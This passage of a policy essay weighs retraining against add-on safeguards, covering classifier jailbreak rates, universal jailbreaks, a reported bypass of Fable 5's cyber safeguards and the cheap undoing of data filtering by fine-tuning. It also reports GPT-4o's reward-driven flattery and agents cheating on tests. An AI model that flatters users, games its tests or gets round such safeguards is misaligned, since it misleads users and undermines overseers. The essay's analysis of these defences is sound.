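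Fable also had a restriction that users couldn't see. Anthropic said in its announcement, which the programmer Willison (2026) quoted, that it had limited the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building systems for pretraining. Fable did not hand these requests to another model. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and that Anthropic walked back the covert limits the day after launch.

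Anthropic was evidently willing to make a model worse at something its customers valued. It said it was responding to recent models' ability to speed up their own development, which is a safety concern. But its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, so the limits also served its commercial interests. The quick reversal shows that customers will object to losing a capability, particularly when the developer hides the loss. Anthropic's description doesn't establish whether it retrained the model or added something around it, so the episode can't count as a core change.

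### Filtering the training data

Filtering training data is a better test of the thesis, because the developer can't switch the missing knowledge back on for a trusted customer. OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss, two models whose weights it released for anyone to download in August 2025. According to the model card, it removed hazardous biological material from the pretraining data, reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o.

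Open release removes most of the alternatives to changing the model itself. Someone running a downloaded model can leave out the classifier, and OpenAI can't monitor their prompts. They can also weaken the model's refusals with further training. OpenAI therefore had good reason to change what the model learned, which fits an argument that firms change the core model when peripheral fixes aren't enough.

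OpenAI filtered GPT-4o's training data even though it kept the model on its own servers, where it could also use classifiers and ban accounts. So at least one developer has made this change to the core model when it had other options.

Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (August 2025) also describes experiments in removing information about weapons of mass destruction before training, with little loss on ordinary tasks. These experiments don't show whether any released Claude model was trained on filtered data. And if filtering does so little harm to performance, a developer that adopts it hasn't shown that it would accept a larger loss. A harder test would be whether it would use a filter that removed a skill many customers pay for, such as finding flaws in software.

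### Pauses in training

Developers have been more willing to accept delays. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its framework requires safeguards during development for such a model, so the Critical threshold affected the company's research as well as its product.

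OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, describes the company's response. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The response also followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After the incident, OpenAI stopped some research until it could properly isolate that work.

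Most of the new safeguards are outside the model. OpenAI separated risky work from the internet and expanded the automated monitoring of its models' actions. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, which is a large recurring cost for a safeguard that doesn't change the model itself.

OpenAI also changed its core models. It began applying its alignment methods at more stages of training for the most capable models. It also improved the reward models that grade a model's behaviour, so that they would better detect and discourage unsafe actions. Training maximises those grades, so this alters what the model is trained to do. These changes may improve the product as well as its safety, because a coding agent that cheats on its tests is also less useful.

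The announcement describes no attempt to remove Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI wants that ability because it expects AI models to do most security work soon, so it kept the capability and accepted delay and higher computing bills. The account comes from OpenAI, which had just suffered an incident and had reason to look careful. But pausing its main training work is stronger evidence of caution than publishing a new policy document, because a pause sets back the company's own work.

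Anthropic announced a longer delay that autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

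A delay may give a developer time to change the core model, since such changes are easiest before pretraining, but it is not itself a core change. The pause in releases suggests that Anthropic was still relying heavily on peripheral fixes. It was prepared to wait for better filters and did not propose releasing a less capable model in the meantime.

### ChatGPT and flattery

Most of the harms so far have been ones that developers fear, but users actually experienced ChatGPT's excessive flattery in 2025. It is also closer to the problem of engagement on social media, because people often like a flattering answer.

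In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model praised bad ideas and endorsed users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that, among other changes, it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

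In a simplified example, an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 in users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality counts for 90% of the reward and ratings for 10%, the honest answer gets the higher reward, 0.77 to 0.63. If quality and ratings count equally, the flattering answer gets the higher reward, 0.75 to 0.65, and training makes flattery more common.

Before OpenAI released the update, a few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI's automated tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the update, so OpenAI released it. It later called that the wrong decision. A product test based on users' approval had outweighed a safety concern, much as the time users spend on a social network can outweigh concerns about their safety.

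OpenAI quickly edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. The table lists these steps and the main measures that followed.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Changed the system prompt | Peripheral fix |
| April 2025 | Restored the earlier GPT-4o | Core change, by reversing one |
| August 2025 | Trained GPT-5 with a reward signal that discouraged flattery | Core change |
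| September 2025 | Began sending sensitive conversations to a slower reasoning model | Peripheral fix |
| September 2025 | Introduced parental controls | Peripheral fix |
| October 2025 | Retrained ChatGPT's default model to respond better to distress | Core change |
| From January 2026 | Estimated users' ages and applied extra protections to likely minors | Peripheral fix |

OpenAI therefore used a peripheral fix as a stopgap and followed it with a core change within about a day. It could move that fast partly because it still had the old model, which customers had been using a week earlier, and restoring a model takes much less work than building a new one. Public ridicule had also given OpenAI a strong reason to withdraw the flattering version.

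The later measures responded to other concerns as well as flattery. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. These only help if a parent and a teenager link their accounts, so they have the same coverage problem as TikTok's Family Pairing. Age prediction applies automatically, but its effect depends on its accuracy.

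This rerouting also differs from Fable's in its purpose. Fable sends a risky request to a less capable model to limit what the user can do with the answer, whereas ChatGPT sends a sensitive conversation to a model that uses more time and computing, which OpenAI hopes will produce a better reply.

The best evidence on what OpenAI would give up came when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. Many users complained that the new model was colder, and some said they had lost a companion. OpenAI had trained a less flattering model and made it the default, but within days it let paying customers go back to GPT-4o. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

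OpenAI made core changes that some users disliked, which counts against the simplest version of the thesis. But it backed down when those users were paying customers, and completed the change once few of them were left. Respect for customers' preferences could explain this as well as concern for revenue could.

### Grok's sexualised images

xAI's response to the misuse of Grok was slower to reach the cause. Grok is a chatbot that xAI has built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X used it to alter photographs of real people, undressing them or putting them in sexualised positions. The victims included children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

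The first significant restriction came on 9 January 2026, when Grok stopped creating and editing images on X for people without a paid subscription. Free users could still reach the image tools through Grok's separate app and website. On 14 January, X announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, which applied to subscribers too. It also said it would block users from generating such images in places where the images were illegal.

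The subscription rule was an access limit. Fewer people could make the images, and those who still could were easier to trace, but the rule left a harmful function in a paid product. Under the cost argument, one would expect such a first step, because it might even have increased revenue.

The block by location must also have been peripheral, or nearly so. If Grok refused a picture in one country and made it in another, the underlying model could still produce it. The measure against editing is harder to classify, because xAI could have added a filter or trained the model to refuse. X didn't say which in its announcement, and didn't mention retraining. xAI may have retrained the image model later, but its public response in January doesn't show that it did.

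The measures didn't fully work. In early February, Reuters reported that Grok still sometimes produced sexualised images of people after Reuters reporters told it those people did not consent.

Vergnolle describes earlier choices that made the problem more likely. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents, when the service had tens of millions of monthly users. xAI also marketed a "spicy" mode for its image and video tool. Vergnolle argues that the company removed guardrails or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She also reports accusations that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. If the accusations are true, xAI needed to change the core model's training data, and filtering the output would not have corrected that.

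X was legally required to assess the risks of its service throughout this period. Vergnolle found that none of its three annual risk reports under the DSA mentioned or assessed Grok. One of them called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" after controls. After studying how X and Grok fit together, she concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it. Scott and Jahangir found that the report for 2026 does acknowledge that AI features can make intimate images cheaper to produce, though it mostly discusses images from elsewhere.

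Firms can also avoid changing the core model by leaving a system out of the risk assessment, a route the cost argument didn't include. If X never listed Grok as a risk, it couldn't consider retraining Grok as a mitigation. X may have sincerely believed the law allowed the omission, since it was unsettled what counted as a "related system". The European Commission is still investigating. The EU has since banned AI tools for making such images, which leaves developers less room to choose.

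### Voluntary promises and legal duties

Developers did most of this under policies that they wrote themselves and can rewrite. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 version dropped that unconditional promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

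Anthropic says it made the change because, if a careful developer stops while careless ones carry on, the careless ones will set the pace of development and the world may be no safer. Anthropic still promises a delay if it is building a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. But it no longer always has to choose between an expensive safeguard and a pause. Nine months after the change it delayed pretraining anyway, so the weaker promise didn't lead to less caution on that occasion.

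Competition affects the other frameworks too. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, although it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Google considers whether other public models already offer the same capability with weaker safeguards. In both cases, if one developer refuses to change its core model, another can more easily leave its own unchanged.

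AI developers' legal duties are recent, since SB 53 and the Commission's power to enforce the AI Act's rules on the most capable models both took effect in 2026. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function already had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. That was well over twice the DSA's threshold for designation, but OpenAI chose its parental controls and age prediction before the Commission designated the service.

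The first documents written for the new laws are less specific about changes to the core model than the voluntary ones. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and describes monitoring, classifiers and human review, but the passage names no training method. For harmful manipulation, such as covert political campaigns, OpenAI says that measures like monitoring after release may work better than testing the model beforehand. That could be right, since a single persuasive message reveals little about a campaign. But it also shifts attention away from the model while OpenAI still describes its approach to the risk as exploratory.

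OpenAI's legal document may simply be vague about training because the company still uses the *Preparedness Framework* alongside it, and the framework names filtering, unlearning and refusal training. But SB 53 also makes it riskier to publish specific promises about training. The unredacted documents that developers must give the EU's AI Office could show whether they make those promises in private.

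## Whether peripheral fixes reduce risk less than core changes

The complaint that firms avoid changing the core model assumes that core changes reduce risk more than peripheral fixes do. If a classifier protects people as well as retraining would, it hardly matters that developers promise the classifier and stay vague about training. Published results give this assumption little support for chatbots that a company runs on its own servers, and stronger support for models that anyone can download. For social media feeds, there is little evidence on either kind of measure.

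### A million harmful exposures

Suppose a platform's users see harmful posts a million times a month, with the views spread about evenly across users. The platform is considering three mitigations: an optional control, a change to its ranking, and a filter that is on for everyone. All the numbers are invented.

| Measure | Classification | Users covered | Cut for each covered user | Exposures prevented |
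|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in control | Peripheral fix | 5% | 50% | 25,000 (2.5%) |
| Ranking change | Core change | 100% | 20% | 200,000 (20%) |
| Default-on filter | Peripheral fix | 100% | 90% | 900,000 (90%) |

The filter prevents the most exposures and the opt-in control the fewest, and both are peripheral fixes. The ranking change does less for each person it reaches than the opt-in control, but it prevents eight times as many exposures because it reaches everyone. How many people a measure reaches and how strongly it affects them matter more here than whether it is peripheral or core. But if the filter catches only 10% of the harmful posts, it prevents half as many exposures as the ranking change.

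The effect of a control also depends on which users turn it on. If the 5% who do are heavy users who account for 30% of the exposures, a control that halves their exposures prevents 15% of the total. But heavy users could also be less likely to turn it on, since a teenager who can't stop watching may be the least likely to set a limit.

Exposures may not be equally harmful either. Suppose dieting videos harm teenagers only once they have seen ten in an evening. A 20% cut brings someone who would have seen 12 just below ten, but someone who would have seen 30 still sees 24. So a 20% cut in exposure could reduce harm by much more or much less than 20%.

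### Tools that users control

Many user tools have limited effect because few people use them. According to TikTok's internal figures, about 1.5% of users had turned on screen-time breaks. Even if the breaks halved those users' exposure, total exposure would fall by less than 1%. But a tool can also be ineffective when everyone has it.

In 2025, Arturo Béjar and researchers at Cybersecurity for Democracy, a university research centre, tested 47 of the 53 safety features that Meta listed for young people on Instagram. The Associated Press article *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises* (2025) describes Béjar as a former Meta employee and whistleblower. The testers set up accounts for imaginary teenagers, supervising parents and people trying to contact teenagers. They tried the tools on new accounts and again two weeks later.

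Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) rated 30 tools (64%) red because they were ineffective or no longer available. Nine (19%) reduced harm but had notable limitations, and eight (17%) worked as advertised. This failure rate is close to the 66% that the European Commission cited in its case against Meta.

Many of the failed tools were central to Teen Accounts, the settings that Meta began applying automatically to teenagers in September 2024. The testers also found that Instagram's design sometimes circumvented its safety tools, and they criticised its search function for recommending self-harm content to teenagers who were looking for something else. A better filter setting might help, but the search function would keep recommending content that the filter would have to catch.

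The 64% figure overstates how badly the existing tools performed, because it includes tools that Meta had dropped without removing them from its list. Fairplay and the other groups behind the publication also campaign for stricter laws, although the research centre didn't write the policy demands. More importantly, the testers checked whether each tool worked, not how many harmful posts it kept from real teenagers, and a working tool may prevent very little if few people use it.

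Reporting buttons may catch less harmful content as it becomes more common. TIME described another 2025 investigation of Instagram, in which 56% of teenage users said they hadn't reported harmful content because they were "used to it now".

Warning labels need a different measure of success. Users still see the post, so the number of exposures stays at a million, and the label helps only if it makes people less likely to believe or share the post. A label that halved the harm from each exposure would do as much good as a ranking change that halved the number of exposures.

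### Experiments that reordered feeds

In the summer of 2024, before the US presidential election, university researchers reordered the X feeds of volunteers. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski et al., 2024) reports results for 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. The researchers used a language model to check political posts for eight kinds of hostility to democracy or the other party, such as support for partisan violence, and targeted posts with at least four of them.

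Researchers ran two experiments in parallel, each with a randomly chosen control group. In one, they moved hostile posts far down the treated users' feeds. In the other, they added more hostile posts to the feeds. After three days of normal use, the altered feeds ran for a week.

| Result compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
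| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, out of 100 | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95% confidence interval for warmth | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Anger while using the feed, out of 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |

Removing more than nine-tenths of the hostile posts changed feelings towards the other party by about two points. Piccardi and colleagues compare that to about three years of change in American polarisation, which is a lot for one week. But the confidence interval runs from almost zero to four points, and a survey after the experiment found no lasting effect on emotions. The study has since appeared in *Science*, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

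The researchers used a browser extension to reorder posts after X had ranked them, leaving X's core model unchanged. X could produce the same feed by changing its ranking formula or by adding a separate step after it. The experiment is good evidence that the order of a feed affects people, but it doesn't show which part of the system should set that order, so it doesn't favor core changes over peripheral ones.

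About three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The Commission thought teenagers could dismiss the screen-time reminders too easily. Automatic reordering has an advantage over those reminders because people can't dismiss a change they don't notice, but they also find it harder to object to it.

The experiment found no significant change in time spent, visits, likes or reshares. If that held across a whole platform, a safer feed might cost less than the economic argument for avoidance implies. But users shown fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group. A drop of more than a third would matter to a platform, and the experiment was too small to tell whether it was real. A 2% fall in viewing time could also be expensive for a large platform, and it would be even harder to detect.

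A later trial followed 9,386 people on several platforms for six months and tested several alternative rankings. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, which summarises the trial, reports an effect of 0.03 standard deviations and calls it small but still important because it compares well with similar experiments. The effect would be 0.75 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. Social trust also rose slightly, but none of the surveys inside the feed showed an effect.

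Some core changes have had no detectable effect on polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues point to large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, which found no evidence that a chronological feed changed political attitudes. Sorting posts by date replaces the whole ranking formula, which is probably as thorough as a core change can be. But a chronological feed can still be full of hostile posts, and a core change has to affect whatever causes the harm in order to reduce the risk.

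These experiments mostly measured political attitudes, not compulsive use or eating disorders in teenagers. They also don't show whether reordering works better than the tools in the Instagram review, which measured something else. They suggest that even a large cut in exposure may have a modest effect on the outcome, so a platform shouldn't treat the cut itself as the reduction in harm.

### How well safeguard classifiers work

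It is easier to measure how often a chatbot gives a useful answer to a dangerous request. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are safeguards trained on examples that follow written rules about what Claude may help with. The company's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that they reduced the jailbreak success rate in tests from 86% to 4.4%.

That first version needed 23.7% more computing. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 3,800.

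Blocking about 95% of attempts may not be enough when one answer could help someone build a weapon. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, a person who made 50 attempts would have about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the company can ban the account. Testers therefore also look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single approach that works on most questions in a field, and people invited to break the first version found one.

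Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), all of whom work at Anthropic, compared four versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a tester's approach counts as a serious failure if it worked on more than five of the questions and got at least half as much detail as an unprotected model gave.

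| Version | Computing cost (earlier version = 100) | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger classifier | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
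| Final version | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final version saves money by reusing calculations the main model has already made and sending only about 5.5% of requests to a separate classifier. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computing cost of running Claude Opus 4. It is still a peripheral fix because it reads the main model's internal activity without changing the model's parameters.

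The version with the lightweight first check clearly uses less compute, but its gain in protection is less certain. At the earlier version's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, and if failures were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. Experts outside the main testing programme also found universal jailbreaks for the newer version, although this took them substantial effort.

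A low average refusal rate can hide a large loss for one group of users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests rerouted to a weaker model. Two months later, a retrained classifier cut this rerouting by about 85%. But questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. For those researchers, the classifier removed much of Fable's value even though the knowledge was still in the model.

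Classifiers can also make it harder for outsiders to check what the protected model can do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to another model.

### How well filtered training data works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested training-data filtering on models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch. The researchers, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, removed biology documents that could be useful for weapons and compared the resulting models with one trained on the unfiltered data.

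The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of hazardous biology knowledge. The team observed no loss of unrelated abilities. Unlike a classifier, filtering doesn't cause refusals, but the model may answer harmless questions about the missing subject poorly.

The researchers then trained the models further on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after initial training. Both methods are core changes, so core changes can differ greatly in how much further training they withstand.

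Filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it. They did well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. A method applied after initial training reduced this problem. Combining it with filtering gave better protection across the tests, but no combination resisted every attack.

Filtering may also work only for some kinds of risk. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to push into bad behaviour. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. If so, filtering would have been a poor remedy for ChatGPT's flattery, and OpenAI's change to the training reward was a more suitable core change.

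A filter that misses very little usually removes a lot of harmless material too. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes one that found 98% of the targeted material, but only 44% of what it removed was targeted. It removed more than 8% of the training data. If a dataset had 1,000 hazardous documents, that filter would remove 980 of them and about 1,250 harmless ones.

A more precise filter can reduce this waste. Rathi and Radford removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.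 The more precise method slightly reduced performance in biology, which is close to medicine, but had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

Filtering became more effective as Rathi and Radford's models grew, but even the largest was small compared with commercial chatbots. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) asks whether models that learn more from each example will need much stricter filtering, and whether they could develop dangerous abilities from harmless data. It is also unclear how to filter out offensive hacking without losing the closely related skills needed to defend computer systems.

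In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, leaving viral proteins out of the data for some of them. The filtered models did worse on tasks involving viruses and about as well on others, and the loss on viral tasks grew with model size. Yet even for the largest model, further training on the missing proteins restored the ability at a computing cost of at most about $80.

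Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that someone could reverse the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 if they already had suitable training data. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting such data to be the main obstacle, and note that the research datasets and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to create. Filtering therefore protects much better when the missing material is scarce, secret or hard to assemble than when anyone can download it, as with many protein sequences.

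### Comparing the two on language models

| | Safeguard classifiers | Filtered training data |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | Successful attacks fell from 86% to 4.4% | Chance-level score on the harder biology test |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38 percentage points more at first; 0.05% in the final version | No refusals, but possibly worse answers on the missing subject |
| Computing cost | 23.7% more at first, later about 1%, for as long as the model runs | Less than 1% of training, paid once |
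| Loss of ability | Blocked subjects are unavailable, sometimes to legitimate experts | None observed in unrelated subjects; a slight loss in neighbouring ones |
| If the weights are public | Anyone running the model can leave the classifier out | The gap remains until someone retrains the model or supplies the information |

The top row doesn't show that either method is stronger, because Anthropic measured how often people got past the protections of a capable commercial model, while O'Brien and colleagues tested the knowledge of much weaker models. A fair comparison would put a classifier on one copy of a model, train a second copy on filtered data, and give both to the same testers. It would also count how many legitimate biology questions each copy answered correctly.

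Even so, the published figures make it hard to accuse a company of avoidance just because it puts a classifier on a model it runs itself. The classifier blocks most attacks with few drawbacks, and the evidence doesn't establish that filtering would have blocked more. The second condition for avoidance, that the core change would have worked at least about as well, is still unproven in that case.

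### When each kind works better

Releasing a model's weights changes the comparison most, because users can then run the model without a separate classifier. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) still see some value in releasing a classifier with the model, because it can prevent accidental misuse and misuse by people with little skill. They work at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases its models' weights. They regard filtering training data as one of the most durable defences, but warn that it is incomplete.

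Access limits can be very effective before a developer releases a model's weights, but they can't restrain anyone who downloads the weights afterwards, and the developer can't recall those copies. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights until it had first let selected security partners test the model and then given more users access through its own service.

If a model stays on the company's servers, a classifier is usually the better first defense against dangerous answers, because the company still controls who can use the model and how. Filtering the training data may still be worthwhile as a backup in case someone gets past the classifier or steals the weights. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could then give trusted users a separate database of the removed material.

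Classifiers are less suited to harm that builds up over many outputs. A filter that checks dieting videos one at a time may pass all of them, even if a teenager watches 30 in an evening. The platform needs a measure that accounts for what the user has already seen. A cap on repeated topics can do this without a core change, but it usually needs a list of themes to count. A core change, such as giving viewing time less weight, can also affect themes that aren't on the list.

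Developers can usually add a classifier faster than they can retrain a model on filtered data. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. After learning of it, the US government restricted foreign access to the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. Within about two weeks, the company had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Training a new model without the relevant knowledge would have taken far longer. However, the new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests, and Anthropic found that weaker models could do what Fable had done in the report, so the fix may have prevented little harm.

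Core changes can also be fast. OpenAI, for example, quickly returned GPT-4o to an earlier version. If a fast core change is available, speed doesn't justify adding a pop-up instead.

Being able to undo a measure is useful when it goes wrong. Anthropic could loosen Fable's biology classifier after two months, which would have been much harder if the company had filtered the training data. But the same flexibility lets a company weaken a classifier when customers complain or a competitor gains ground. A regulator worried that a company will change its mind has some reason to prefer the measure that is harder to reverse.

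Researchers are trying to get the advantages of both. *Beyond Data Filtering* proposes training a model so that hazardous knowledge collects in a designated set of parameters, which the developer can then remove. Maiwald and colleagues note that this could produce one version for trusted users and another for everyone else. The method also works better than filtering when some hazardous documents go undetected. But according to Tse and colleagues, researchers have so far demonstrated it only on fairly small models.

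### Why many researchers recommend both

The usual argument for layering measures is that they fail in different circumstances. In the opening example, the ranking change leaves 800,000 harmful exposures. If the filter still catches 90% of those, 80,000 get through, compared with 100,000 with the filter alone.

The benefit of combining the ranking change with the filter depends on whether they miss the same exposures. If the ranking change prevents only exposures that the filter would have caught, 100,000 still get through, but if it prevents all the exposures that the filter would have missed, none get through. A company therefore has to test measures together, because their separate success rates aren't enough to predict the combined effect.

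Some evidence suggests that combining measures helps. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering training data and later training protected their models better together than separately, partly because the later training dealt with information supplied in the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar advantage in combining a separate classifier with one that uses the main model's internal activity, since the two tended to make different mistakes. Both classifiers are peripheral fixes, so combining measures can help without a core change. But someone who stole the weights could run the model without either classifier, while the effects of filtering the training data would remain.

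Layering safeguards also has drawbacks. Each extra classifier can block additional harmless requests, and managers may relax one safeguard because they trust the next. A long list of measures can also contain fewer independent safeguards than it seems to. Ten screen-time tools offer little more protection than one if a teenager who wants to keep scrolling can dismiss them all.

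## What firms do when the law ranks or names the fix

Platforms may favour screen-time tools because the DSA lets them choose, or they may favour them under any law. Finding out which requires looking at firms with less choice. Lawmakers have limited firms' choice by ranking measures, naming a design change, capping what a firm can gain from its own judgement, and banning a function. None of these rules isolates the effect of limiting choice, because a stricter law usually also brings bigger fines or a different regulator. Several are also too new to have results.

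### Rules that rank the measures

Workplace safety has the best-known ranking, the *hierarchy of controls*. An employer should first try to eliminate a hazard, then replace it with something less dangerous, then separate workers from it with engineering controls such as guards or ventilation. Administrative controls, such as training and warning signs, come next, and protective equipment comes last. A workshop that cleans metal parts with a toxic solvent would first ask whether the parts need cleaning, then consider a water-based cleaner, an extractor hood, shorter shifts and, finally, masks. Signs and masks rank low because they work only if people do the right thing every time, and a reminder that a teenager can dismiss has the same weakness.

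Exceptions can greatly weaken a ranking. US noise rules require employers to use feasible engineering or administrative controls before they rely on ear protection. But since 1983 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, has generally not penalised an employer whose ear-protection programme works and costs less than those controls. If quieter machines would cost $200,000 and an effective ear-protection programme $60,000, the employer can use ear protection instead. OSHA proposed a stricter reading of "feasible" in 2010 but dropped it in January 2011 after businesses objected. Under the current policy, employers can choose much as the cost argument predicts, even though the rule ranks their options.

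EU medical device law has a shorter ranking. A manufacturer must first reduce risks as far as possible through safe design and manufacture, then add protective measures such as alarms, and then give users safety information and, where appropriate, training. If a nurse could attach a feeding tube to a line that runs into a vein, the manufacturer should give the two lines connectors that don't fit together before relying on a printed warning. For riskier devices, an independent body checks the manufacturer's work before the device goes on sale, whereas a DSA auditor examines a platform that is already running. The ranking's own effect is hard to tell because the EU's 1993 rules had much the same order, which leaves no recent period without it for comparison.

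Article 9(5) of the AI Act applies a similar order to high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through the system's design and development, as far as is technically feasible. It must then control any remaining risks and give the organisations that use the system information and, where appropriate, training. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) describes an experimental hiring tool that Amazon abandoned because it favoured men, having learned from mostly male applicants. Under Article 9(5), the provider of such a tool would have to try to correct the bias in the tool itself before relying on a warning to employers.

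Article 9 puts design first, but it covers the whole system rather than the core model alone, so a provider could argue that an output filter is part of the design and ranks alongside retraining. The order clearly disfavours warnings, though it may do little to settle the choice between a classifier and a new model.

No AI provider has to follow this ranking yet, so there is no evidence of how providers respond to it. Article 9 was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

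Although the law ranks design first, its transition rules could discourage firms from changing the core model. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Suppose a company launches a hiring tool in October 2027 and discovers a year later that it underrates older applicants. Retraining the model might count as a significant change, in which case the company would have to meet all the high-risk requirements and have the system assessed against them. Sending employers a warning probably wouldn't trigger those obligations.

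### Rules that name a design change

The UK's Online Safety Act comes closer than the DSA to telling platforms what to do with their feeds. Since 25 July 2025, services that children are likely to use have had to protect them from harmful content. The communications regulator, Ofcom, recommends ways to do this in its codes of practice. Ofcom's *A summary of our decisions* explains that services with a medium or high risk of harmful content should configure their algorithms so that children don't see the most harmful kinds, including material that promotes suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. They should also take appropriate action to protect children from other harmful content.

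According to Ofcom's *Protection of Children Code of Practice for user-to-user services*, a firm that adopts the recommended measures counts as complying with the related duties. It can use alternatives, but it must then keep a record of what it did and how it thinks this meets those duties.

A platform could make even the recommended change to feeds without a core change. Instead of lowering a harmful post's score in the ranking formula, it could use a peripheral fix, such as a classifier that removes the post before ranking starts. The Act also limits the duties to harm that comes from the nature of the content, not from the fact of its dissemination. The duties may therefore only partly cover a run of individually harmless dieting videos, which was the European Commission's concern about TikTok in November.

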